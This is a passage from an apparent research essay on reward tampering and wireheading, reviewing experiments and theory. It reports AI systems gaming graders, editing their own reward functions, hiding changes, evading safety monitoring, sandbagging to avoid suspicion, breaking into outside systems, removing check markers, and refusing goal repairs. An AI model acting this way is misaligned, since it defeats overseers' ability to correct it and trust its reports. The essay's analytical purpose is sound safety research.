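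The experiment shows that models exploited an indicator, but not that they valued it. Training used REINFORCE, and a high grade always came before a high reward, so a model could learn to write high grades without knowing what they were for. One way to check would be to tell a trained model that low grades now earn more reward. It should switch to low grades if it wants reward, and keep writing high ones if it has only learned a habit.

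### A reward with a ceiling

Designers might hope to prevent wireheading by limiting how much an agent can gain from it. Metoyer tested this with agents that have three artificial needs: to see new places, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number from 0 to 1. It starts at 0.5, grows slowly and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The agent's total drive D is the sum of the squares of its needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step the agent earns the amount by which its drive has fallen:

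rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

The final drive D_T cannot be less than 0, so the agent cannot earn more than 0.75 this way. If it presses a button that resets all three needs to 0 on the first step, it earns the full 0.75. Pressing the button again later gains nothing overall. If the needs grow back to 0.1 each, the agent loses 0.03 while they are growing, and the second press only returns that 0.03.

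The agents also had a task. In the main one, DoorKey, an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Success gives a reward of 1, minus up to 0.9 for the time taken. The shortest solution typically takes 17 steps and earns about 0.98, so an agent does best by relieving its needs and then completing the task.

Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of the task. An agent that never solves the task can earn at most 0.75 in total. Plans with a button press at the start, and sometimes another just before the goal, earned at least 1.46 on every layout where they were tested, even after discounting for delay. On a smaller grid, where Metoyer could compute the optimum exactly, the best policy was to press the button once or twice and still reach the goal.

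The trained agents solved the task in only 2 of 80 runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They solved a second task, which ended with picking up a ball, in none of the 20 runs with the button and all 20 without it.

### Satisfied agents that never learned the task

Across the four DoorKey settings, the typical agent pressed the button on 6% to 27% of steps. An agent choosing at random among the seven available actions would press it on about 14% of steps, so these agents had not become obsessed with the button. The typical agent's choices overall were still close to random. It picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%.

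Yet the agents collected 93% to 96% of the maximum reward available from their needs. Metoyer offers an untested explanation. An agent that acts at random presses the button about once every seven steps, which keeps its needs low and earns it most of the 0.75 before it has learned anything. Reaching the goal brings a larger reward but rarely happens by chance, and the frequent small rewards from the button may make it hard for the agent to learn from the larger one.

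The agents' histories fit this account. Nearly all reached the goal by chance at some point, typically after about 27,000 of their 2 million training steps. But of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn how to get there, so most had no skill that tampering could displace.

Without the button, the artificial needs helped. Agents that had them solved DoorKey in 20 of 20 runs under one common setting, compared with 11 of 20 for agents with only the task reward. When the button was added, agents with the same needs solved it in 1 of 20.

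Metoyer then charged the agents for each press.

| Cost per press | Runs solved, out of 20 | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% |

A penalty of 0.1 per press is small compared with a reward of nearly 1 for solving the task, but it adds up for an agent that presses constantly. With no penalty, the typical agent pressed about 39 times an episode. At 0.01 per press, the penalties for those presses would total 0.39, which still leaves a net gain from a reward of 0.75. At 0.1 they would total 3.9, making random pressing a very bad policy. Metoyer had not expected so small a penalty to work, and had predicted before the run that only 3 of the 20 agents would solve the task.

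### Wireheading as an optimum and as a learning failure

Wireheading was the best available policy for Africa and Ting's models, as it was for Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker, but for Metoyer's agents it was a mistake even when judged by the reward they were trained on. Calling both results wireheading hides this difference, which affects what to expect from more capable systems.

A better learner should tamper more if tampering is the most rewarding plan, but less if tampering results from failing to learn a more rewarding one. Metoyer's results therefore give no reason to think a highly capable agent with the same rewards would abandon the task, although it would still press the button once or twice.

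The remedies differ too. If Africa and Ting had subtracted 0.1 from the reward whenever a model gave itself the top grade, a summary with that grade would still have received 0.9, far more than the 0.20 it would have received with honest grading. The penalty would have had to exceed about 0.8 before honest grading produced more reward. A much smaller penalty worked on Metoyer's agents because solving the task already produced more reward, and they only needed help to discover this.

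Having an agent use its present goals to judge any plan to tamper also does not prevent a learning failure. Metoyer's agents never made such a plan. They pressed the button by chance, got rewarded, and failed to learn much else.

This result supports only limited conclusions, because Metoyer tested two small tasks and one learning algorithm, PPO, with almost all of its settings fixed. One of the fixed settings controls how strongly training encourages random behaviour. Changing it could affect the results considerably, since the failed agents behaved almost randomly.

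### Language models in small worlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned a set of simple grid worlds into text so that language models could act in them. Each world produces an observed reward, and some also keep a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. The models saw the grid and a list of moves, but the prompt did not state the goal.

The world closest to wireheading is the one with the tomatoes and the misleading bucket. Opryshko and colleagues also used a version of it. The agent's observed reward counts the plants that look watered, while the hidden score counts the plants that are actually watered.

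| Model, with no training on the task | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |

GPT-5-mini's observed reward was nearly four times its hidden score. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had the lowest observed reward and watered the most tomatoes, though its score was about a third of the maximum.

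The gap may not show tampering, because the models had no description of the goal or the reward. A model might step into a bucket to explore, or because a bucket is a sensible place to go when there are tomatoes to water. Çağatan and Zhao found that good behaviour can be misleading in a similar way. In a world that tests whether agents avoid being shut down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent safety score because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

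Not knowing the goal explains at least some of the failures. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in a simplified boat race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. The Thinking version reached 48 without that instruction.

They also trained smaller Qwen models with reinforcement learning, but not in the tomato world, so this part of the study concerns reward hacking, not tampering. In the boat race, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over a single arrow tile. This earned them an observed reward of about 22, while their hidden score ended near 0. Completing laps would have earned roughly 50 on both measures, so stepping back and forth was a bad choice even for an agent that cared only about reward.

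This is also a learning failure, but the cause is nearly the opposite. Metoyer's agents kept acting almost randomly, whereas these models were competent enough to find a rewarding trick immediately. Training reinforced the trick before they had ever completed a lap, so they had nothing better to compare it with.

Encouraging the models to explore did not stop the exploits. A small bonus for varied behaviour had no effect on them, and a bonus ten times as large made the output incoherent. In another world, a shortcut was penalised only when a supervisor was present. Prompting the model to consider unexplored areas delayed its use of the shortcut but did not prevent it. However, taking the shortcut while the supervisor was away earned more observed reward, so the exploit was an optimum in that world and better exploration should not have been expected to remove it.

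### From flattery to editing the reward

Some models have tampered with a reward function without being trained to do so. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. At first the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views, and later by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. The researchers then tested the model by giving it access to a copy of its own training code, including the function that set its reward.

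The model edited its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those, it also tried to hide the change. A model given only ordinary helpfulness training never tampered in 100,000 trials, though at the first model's rate it would have done so about 137 times.

This is better evidence of a general tendency than Africa and Ting's result, because the researchers never rewarded the model for editing the function. What the model had learned from flattery and false checklists carried over to a new way of cheating. It could have learned an interest in reward, or a more general readiness to cheat when cheating is easy, and the experiment does not show which. In more than 99.8% of trials, the model did not edit the function.

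Anthropic found that training the model to be harmless had no significant effect on how often it tampered. Training it not to flatter users reduced tampering substantially but did not eliminate it. The researchers had made tampering easier than normal by telling the model that it was in training and giving it a private place to plan. They did not claim that models in ordinary use at the time would behave this way.

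Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed this evidence in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Three of them independently rated each study on whether it measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole behaviour, and whether its results would carry over to real use. The flattery experiment was rated "proceed with caution" on all three. They judged the evidence for reward hacking as a whole "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability that models behave this way.

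Their main doubt was whether models would do this without such an artificial series of lessons. That was fair for the 2024 experiment, but Uuk and colleagues stopped looking for studies in August 2025, and some of the more relevant work came out later.

### Training on tasks that reward cheating

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which used the kind of coding tasks that the company trains its models on. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, models that learned to cheat on these tasks went on to behave badly in other ways. This partly answers the objection about artificial lessons, since developers use such tasks anyway.

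However, a model can behave badly without wireheading. One that has learned to think of itself as a cheat might lie or sabotage work without caring about its score. To show that a model values its score, an experiment has to find that the bad behaviour depends on whether it can raise the score.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, come much closer to that. They trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew were open to cheating. They wanted to see what might have happened if the company had not worked to prevent reward hacking. They called the trained model Hacker-Opus.

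In simulated tests, Hacker-Opus was willing to tamper with its own reward function. It also attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key, in one case after describing them as real, and tried to get round safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. Before it was trained in reward hacking, the model had made no unauthorised attacks.

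Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader, or when no bad behaviour would earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or secure reward beyond the current episode. They conclude that it appears to seek reward within the episode, and they found no sign that it does so as part of a larger plan.

Hacker-Opus is probably the best case so far of a model that cares about its indicator for its own sake. But researchers deliberately trained it on faulty tasks, and a failure to find a long-term goal does not rule one out. Qi and colleagues say that its misalignment is very hard to detect with ordinary tests of behaviour, which should reduce confidence in any conclusion about what else it does or doesn't want.

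### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Another approach is to change what a model believes its grader will reward and see whether its behaviour changes too. It should change if the model is trying to please the grader, but not if the model is following a fixed habit.

Højmark and colleagues measure how far a model follows what its grader rewards, rather than what its developer wants, by training two copies of the model on invented documents. For the first copy, they generate thousands of memos, articles and transcripts from a world in which the grader rewards one thing and the developer's leadership wants the opposite. For the second, they swap the two preferences. They then give both copies the same task and compare their behaviour.

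The documents describe what each party prefers but never show an AI acting on those preferences, so the model has no example to imitate. They also have to give the grader and another party conflicting preferences, because in early trials a model that learned about one party's preference tended to attribute it to the others. A model whose goal was to please users could then have followed the grader's preference on the assumption that users shared it.

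To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified which of these each model was trained to please. It did less well with the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish the job only by breaking the promise.

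| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. After reading invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the job, it broke the promise 87% of the time, close to its rate before it saw any invented documents. It may already have assumed that the grader rewards finishing the job.

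A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern. So did tests of trivial programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. In those tests, the late version sided with the grader more than the early one did, while the model's choices between users, leadership and European law changed much less.

Training a model to cheat also made its behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader. Redwood Research supplied a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to edit the tests that checked its code. On one question of programming style, these beliefs shifted the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version's by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

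These results are hard to explain as a collection of narrow tricks. The cheating model's training had not taught it that graders like a particular way of writing lists, yet it adopted that style once it believed they did. However, the o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and training on invented documents might change a model in unintended ways.

The method also cannot show why the model wants to please its grader. Some people who saw o3's reasoning from late in this training run concluded that the model just wants reward on the current episode, and found that reassuring. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disagrees and says the right interpretation is "we can't tell what it is".

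### What models think about while they work

Some models explicitly mention the grader in their reasoning. In tests designed to elicit this, the early and late versions of o3 reasoned about grading in 30% to 32% of their transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Counting only the transcripts with written reasoning about grading would therefore miss some cases.

Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from developers' reports on other models. During training, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. A version of Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers to a task but deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

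Claude Fable 5 may be the most informative case. Anthropic's researchers found that the model internally distinguished tasks by how easy they were to cheat on. When they suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. Turner had pointed out that training need not make a network represent its reward, but this model did represent its grader and used that representation to score well.

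None of this establishes that the models want a high score for its own sake. Many good students ask what will be on the exam, and they may do so because they love grades or because they need the qualification. The Mythos case suggests an instrumental motive, or at least a mixed one, since the model gave up part of its score to avoid suspicion.

The same doubt applies to the largest incident so far. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research investigated, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents worked together for days on ways to make the scorer accept cheating. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, their apparent motive was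 to understand how the scorer worked.

Agents that go to such lengths over a scorer are clearly pursuing the indicator, but this doesn't establish why. They were taking a test, and an agent would want to know how the scorer worked whether it valued its score, hoped to gain something by passing, or took passing to be its assignment. The transcripts are also imperfect evidence of motive, because 7% of those the investigators examined were spoofed.

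### How to tell a final interest from an instrumental one

To find out why a model pursues a high score, an experimenter has to separate the score from everything a high score usually brings. Suppose a model must choose among three outcomes and believes it will get whichever it picks.

| Outcome | Score | Quality of the work | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Good | The developer replaces the model |
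| B | High, then deleted unseen | Bad | The developer replaces the model |
| C | Low | Bad | The developer keeps the model in use |

A model that cares about the work should choose A. A model that values the score for its own sake should choose B, even though nobody will ever see the score. A model that wants a high score only to stay in use should choose C, which keeps it in use without the score.

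Asking a model to pick from a table would not work, because the model would recognise the test and might give the answer it expected graders to like. Højmark and colleagues report that models already do this. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user.

Their method of changing beliefs could be extended to avoid this. The invented documents would vary both what the grader rewards and whether anybody uses the score. Some copies of the model would learn that developers use scores to decide how to train models and which ones to keep. Others would learn that the computer deletes each score as soon as the episode ends. If the late version of o3 wanted the score only for what it leads to, the 78-point difference in promise-breaking should shrink towards zero among the copies that believe the scores are deleted. If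 it valued the score itself, the difference should stay about the same.

A difference that persisted could also come from habit, because a model that has satisfied graders through millions of episodes might keep doing so when it no longer matters, without wanting anything. The experimenter would therefore need to add a way of raising the score that training had never rewarded, such as the bug in Redwood Research's example. A reward-seeker would use the bug, while a schemer would leave it alone and a model with only a habit of writing what graders like would have no reason to use it.

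The experimenter must also decide which score to offer. A model that cares only about the current episode would not mind if someone deleted its score an hour later. A model that wanted developers to select it would lose interest if it knew nobody used the score, and the test would wrongly class it with models that have some further plan. To identify such a model, the experimenter could offer selection without further consequences, for instance by marking the model as the winner and never running it again.

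## Whether the failure survives self-modification

An AI that can rewrite its own code could remove its own faults, but it could also introduce new ones. For wireheading, this raises three separate questions:

- Would a sound agent rewrite itself into one that wireheads?
- Would an agent that already has the failure repair itself?
- Would it protect the failure on purpose?

Wireheading may or may not survive self-modification. It could survive, for example, because an agent that wireheads has the same reasons to refuse a repair that a sound agent has to refuse a change to its goals.

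### Why isolated errors tend not to last

Yudkowsky considered these questions in 2001 for what he called a seed AI, which can read and change all of its own code and uses this ability to become more intelligent. A feature of such an AI lasts only if the AI knows about it and its current goals justify it. Otherwise the AI will eventually delete the feature as dead code or replace it with something better.

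Suppose the AI uses a fast sorting routine and somebody swaps it for a slow one. The AI will switch back when it notices. If somebody also deletes its memory of the fast routine, it will eventually reinvent it. But the AI will remove a feature that serves no goal. For example, programmers could write special code that makes a young AI believe the sky is green, whatever its cameras show. Once the AI can examine its own beliefs, it will notice the anomaly and correct it.

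A self-crediting error is like the green sky example. If the weather AI's cloud-seeding routine has given itself a top mark, that mark serves none of the AI's goals. An AI that compares its ledger with what happened to the air pressure will find the mark too high. On this account, isolated errors become less likely to survive as the AI becomes more intelligent.

H59 survived in Eurisko partly because the program had no representation of what its ratings were for. Yudkowsky thought even a moderately mature AI would recognise the results of such an error as bad.

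### Raising 90% to 100%

One might still expect an instrumental goal to lead an AI to inflate its estimate of that goal's usefulness. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI thinks an instrumental goal has a 90% chance of leading to the goal above it, and decides how much time and effort to spend on the instrumental goal partly based on this figure. If the stored figure rose to 100%, the AI would pursue the instrumental goal more, so raising the figure appears to serve that goal.

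Suppose the weather AI can either seed clouds or run pumps tomorrow, and either method will raise the air pressure by 10 units if it works. Seeding has a 90% chance of working and the pumps have a 95% chance, so the expected gains are 9 and 9.5, and the AI runs the pumps. If it changed the stored figure for seeding to 100%, it would expect a gain of 10 and choose seeding. But seeding would still work only 90% of the time, so the edit would lower the average gain from 9.5 units to 9.

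An AI that predicts tomorrow's choice can see this downside before it makes the edit. One that checks only whether the edit would lead to more seeding will miss it, because the downside comes from not running the pumps.

Yudkowsky argued that instrumental goals cannot make such edits on their own, because a single decision process chooses every action, including every change to the code, by how well it should serve the final goals. This is true of only some designs. In Eurisko, the heuristic H59 could write to the system's records without the approval of any such process.

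The argument also relies on a distinction between a goal's content and its representation in memory. The content of the weather AI's goal is higher air pressure, and the representation is some pattern of bits. The AI has good reason to keep those bits intact, because it would act wrongly if they changed, but it doesn't have to value them for their own sake.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with two people explaining what they care about. One says he cares about hamburgers because if he didn't, he would end up with fewer hamburgers, which is circular. The other refuses a lobotomy because he values his intelligence, which is not circular even though his frontal lobes take part in the decision.

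### Why sealing off the goals works only for a while

Yudkowsky expected a protected layer of code like Eurisko's to work only while an AI was young. He proposed a similar rule for that stage, under which the AI would treat any change that refers explicitly to its goal system as possibly dangerous and would not make the change unless it could predict the results. The AI would follow this rule because its programmers had told it that such changes usually turn out badly, not because the code was locked.

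A permanent seal on the goal system has two problems. An AI that understands what its goal system is for may be able to improve it, and the seal blocks improvements as well as damage. The AI may also see no reason for the seal, in which case it will treat the seal as a flaw to remove. The programmers then need another restriction to protect the first, and another to protect that one, and they have to worry each time the AI becomes more intelligent. Yudkowsky wanted safeguards that the AI would have chosen for itself.

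He expected the rule to relax just when the AI needed more freedom, because by then it would be able to predict in detail what a change would do. But a system could become very good at editing code long before it can foresee how its edits will affect its goals.

Yudkowsky also conceded that one kind of error is especially dangerous. For example, a programmer might ask an AI for the time every evening for eight weeks, always between 6:22 and 6:53, and then one day ask at 7:13. If the AI has formed a habit of starting its answer with "six", it will say 6:13. It will want to correct this habit because it wants to give the right time. Many harmless slips like this should also appear before a harmful one does.

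However, Yudkowsky saw "a genuine scenario for catastrophic failure" if the habit affects decisions to modify the goal system. A mistake in such a decision could change the standard the AI would later use to recognise the mistake. He recommended that the AI look unusually far ahead before making such a decision, and never make one out of habit.

### When the indicator is already the final goal

So far the AI has judged each error by a final goal that is still sound. Yudkowsky acknowledged that, strictly speaking, this part of the argument covered only instrumental goals.

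Suppose the weather AI's final goal has become the number in its counter, and its programmers offer a patch that would make it care about air pressure again. The counter would read 10 if the AI accepted the patch and did its job, but 1,000 if it refused and overwrote the counter. The AI refuses because it judges the patch by its current goal, just as a sound AI does when it refuses to wirehead.

An AI that is only partly affected may be no easier to repair. Suppose it gives a weight w to the counter and 1 − w to the air pressure. Working scores 10 at any weight because both numbers are 10, while overwriting the counter scores 1,000w, so the AI overwrites it once w exceeds 1%.

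Suppose the programmers offer to set w to zero. If w is below 1%, the AI will work either way, so it has no reason to want the repair. If w is above 1%, the repair would make the AI work but lower its score from 1,000w to 10, so on these figures the AI refuses.

Yudkowsky's answer was an AI that can question its final goals. It would treat its code as evidence of what its programmers thought its goals should be. Writing a craving for ice cream into its code would have no more effect than telling it that it ought to crave ice cream. If it found that it valued its counter, it could trace this to a bug and discard the value.

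This is a reasonable answer for an AI that already has the attitude and keeps it. But the attitude is part of the goal system, and Yudkowsky accepted that some circularity may be unavoidable when an AI uses its goal system to judge parts of that same system. He also wrote, "If the AI doesn't want to be Friendly, you've already lost," using "Friendly" to mean benevolent. An AI that simply values its counter has no reason to care what its programmers meant.

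Somebody else would then have to find the fault. Yudkowsky suggested a flight recorder that logs every input with its exact timing, so that programmers can reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment. They could look for when its goals changed, even if the AI had since hidden the change. A full check would require as much computing as the AI had used since it started running.

Even an agent willing to accept correction might lose the ability to learn from it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a conflict between an agent's ability to keep learning and changes that improve its expected performance. If the agent keeps expanding the range of hypotheses it can represent, a limited number of corrections may no longer generalise to new cases.

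### Three ways to value a rewrite

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and two co-authors prove when an agent would rewrite its own goals. At each step, their agent chooses both an action in the world and its next utility function. They compare three ways of valuing this choice.

Let uₜ be the utility function the agent has at the present step t, and let hₖ be the history up to a later step k. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later utility count for less. In slightly simplified form, the agents add up:

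- Hedonistic: Σ γ^(k−t) · uₖ₊₁(hₖ). Each step gets its score from whatever utility function the agent has chosen by then.
- Ignorant: Σ γ^(k−t) · uₜ(hₖ). The present function scores every step, and the agent predicts the future as though a rewrite would not change its behaviour.
- Realistic: Σ γ^(k−t) · uₜ(hₖ). The present function scores every step, and the agent correctly predicts how a rewrite would change its behaviour.

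The hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that gives everything the maximum score. The ignorant agent is indifferent to whether it rewrites itself. The realistic agent rewrites itself only in ways that leave its later choices just as good by its original utility function.

The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that makes the agent's utility function always return 1. A hedonistic agent types the command, but a realistic agent doesn't, because it foresees that it would then stop trying to win.

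The choice between working and overwriting shows how the three differ. Suppose the weather AI acts for two days, does not discount the future, and starts with a utility function equal to the rise in air pressure. Each day it can work, which raises the pressure by 10, or overwrite its counter, which leaves the pressure unchanged. On the first day it can also replace its utility function with one that always returns 1,000. It would then have no reason to work, so we assume it does nothing on the second day.

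| Agent | Work both days | Overwrite the counter both days | Work and rewrite the utility function | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 20 | 0 | 2,000 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 20 | 0 | 20 | No preference between working and rewriting |
| Realistic | 20 | 0 | 10 | Works |

The hedonistic agent starts with a goal about the world and sees no value in overwriting the counter, yet it still corrupts its own goal. So besides having a goal about the world, an agent has to judge the future by the goals it has now.

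The ignorant agent does this, but it wrongly expects to keep working after the rewrite. If it settled such ties by tossing a coin, it would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping its original utility function through ten steps. In Everitt and colleagues' world of rocks and diamonds, an agent that ignored such changes was useful because it let the user correct it, but here the same indifference leaves the agent open to accidents.

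### What the theorem protects

The theorem about realistic agents implies that they preserve whatever utility function they start with. If the weather AI's original function is the counter reading, a realistic agent values overwriting the counter on both days at 2,000, working on both days at 20, and working and then rewriting its utility function at 10. It therefore overwrites the counter and keeps its utility function.

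Everitt, Filan and their co-authors say that their theorem does not prevent a chess agent from altering the chessboard program to report wins. They reserve the word "wireheading" for such tampering and treat goal rewriting as a separate problem. The theorem therefore gives a sound agent a reason not to rewrite its goals, but it does not correct an agent whose goal was the indicator from the start.

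The theorem covers every optimal plan, whereas Hibbard had shown only that some optimal plan leaves the agent unmodified. The stronger result is useful because an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily might not pick the safe plan. But the agent must start with an optimal plan and know what each rewrite will do. The guarantee also covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so a rewritten agent might behave badly if it reached some other situation by accident.

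Realistic agents also have reasons to change themselves in ways their designers don't want. If designers intend an agent's utility function to change as the agent learns what people want, the agent will prefer to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove its tendency to explore if exploring lowers its expected utility.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to convert a goal into one that accepts updates through designated channels. It proves that, under certain conditions, the converted goal does at least as well by the original goal's standard as any other goal that accepts such updates. It also reports that the conversion removes incentives for deliberate self-modification. If this works in practice, programmers could repair even an agent that values its counter, provided they converted its goal beforehand.

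### A reward-seeker that guards its code

Ring and Orseau studied whether an agent with a delusion box would protect itself. In this version of their model, the world can read and overwrite the agent's code. At each step the agent sends the box a program, acts in the world and proposes the next version of its own code.

They compared the reward-seeker with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at every step where its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They argue that the two behave identically if:

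- the code can take only two forms, the original agent and a "simpleton" that always acts in the same way and makes the box report a reward of 0;
- the agent can forge its reward without losing other information, including information about its true reward; and
- the agent already knows exactly how its world works.

As long as the original reward-seeker is running, it programs the box to report a reward of 1. If the simpleton replaces it, the reward is 0. The survival agent likewise gets a utility of 1 while its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. If the simpleton took over for good after 40 steps, each agent would have collected a total of 40. Since both agents assign the same value to each possible future, they make the same choices.

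Ring and Orseau think the result applies more generally, and expect an agent that has to learn about its world to behave in much the same way. But the result depends heavily on the restriction to two forms of code. If the reward-seeker could choose a faster version of itself that used the box just as well, it would have no reason to refuse, while the survival agent would lose all its utility by switching. So in a richer world, a reward-seeker should protect its supply of forged rewards, and protect its exact code only to the extent that the supply depends on it.

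An agent that must prove each rewrite is an improvement can still wirehead. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes its code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility, but Ring and Orseau note that this requirement would not stop an agent from using the delusion box. If the agent's utility is the reward it observes, proving that the box will bring more reward also proves that using it is an improvement.

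*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes a related problem in systems that verify changes before accepting them. Such a system's true performance can fall because its stand-in measure differs from the real objective, even though it never modifies its goals.

### Agents that choose slightly badly

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that they always choose the best action, which no real agent does. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose choices can fall short of the best by a small amount ε. The agent can earn at most 1 at each step, so its discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ).

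They prove that by step t, self-modification can reduce the agent's future utility by as much as the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ). A loss of δ at step t counts today as only γ^(t−1) · δ, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε today may accept a rewrite that will lower its utility by ε/γ^(t−1) at step t. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit rises as follows:

| Step | Largest possible loss of future utility |
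|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.1 |
| 45 | 1 |
| 67 | 10, which is everything |

Because the agent discounts the future, a rewrite that will ruin it at step 67 looks almost harmless at step 1. With γ = 0.99, the agent would take about 900 steps to lose everything. Measured by its discounted standard, it never loses more than 0.01. But Tětek and colleagues point out that designers may discount only because the distant future is too hard to compute, while still caring how the agent performs later.

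Other faults do not grow in this way. Suppose an agent always chooses the option it rates best, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, it can lose at most 0.2 out of 10. The ability to rewrite itself does not raise this limit, because the agent never chooses a rewrite that it rates as worse. The same holds for an agent with slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong discount factor.

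This supports Yudkowsky's concession, because only faults in how the agent chooses its rewrites can grow. It offers little reassurance about an agent that has already made the indicator its final goal, since self-modification may never reduce an error even if it does not enlarge it. Such an agent's utility function might also be wrong by as much as 1 at each step, and the formula would then allow a loss of 20 when the agent can lose only 10.

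These are worst-case results. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that nobody corrects it. They do not claim that a typical agent would deteriorate this quickly, and their proof does not show that a deteriorating agent would end up wireheading.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the Gödel machine's proof with a practical test. Their system begins with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. The agent studies records of its performance, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.

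The system then tests the new version on programming problems and archives it if it can still edit code. Any archived version can be chosen as a parent of further versions, but those with higher scores are more likely to be. The language model never changes, and the agents cannot alter the procedure that selects parents.

Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved on the benchmark SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later system that solved 78.3% of a set of 60 problems from the same benchmark.

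Zhang and colleagues also used the system to try to fix a fault in the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out the results of tests it had never run. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever the model really used a tool. If the model's own text contained those markers, it was imitating a tool. An agent could score up to 2, with one point for avoiding such imitations and another for using tools in every call to the model.

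In 150 rounds, one version reached 1.67 with real improvements, such as filtering out invented tool results. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two changes by removing the markers the check needed to detect an imitation, which left the problem unsolved. The researchers had told the agents not to change the markers and had hidden the checking code from them. Agents gamed the check more often when they could see that code.

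In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this was input tampering, because the checking code was intact but no longer received the information it needed. A comment in the edited code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, so the agent may have been just tidying up, and the edit does not show that the agent wanted a high score. The new version would have received the same score whatever the agent's motive.

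### Self-correction and selection

Yudkowsky's argument for self-correction applies to an AI that improves itself, which he distinguished from a population of AIs that evolves. A self-improving AI keeps a feature if it recognises the feature and its goals justify it, while an evolving population keeps the features that the tests reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine has an intelligent editor, but test scores determine which versions are most likely to have descendants, so the argument does not cover it. The system never checks whether a change serves the purpose behind the score, and the researchers were the ones who noticed that the markers had gone.

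Yudkowsky suggested a precaution for anyone who did try to evolve AIs. They should screen each change twice, first with a tenth of their capacity and then with all of it. The first check should catch everything, and if the second ever catches something the first missed, they should stop using the method. By that standard, the missing markers would have been a reason to stop this run.

Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a self-improving system a part that it cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. Lenat's group did something similar with Eurisko. A protected evaluator would also need information that the agents could not falsify.

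### Tampering in later systems

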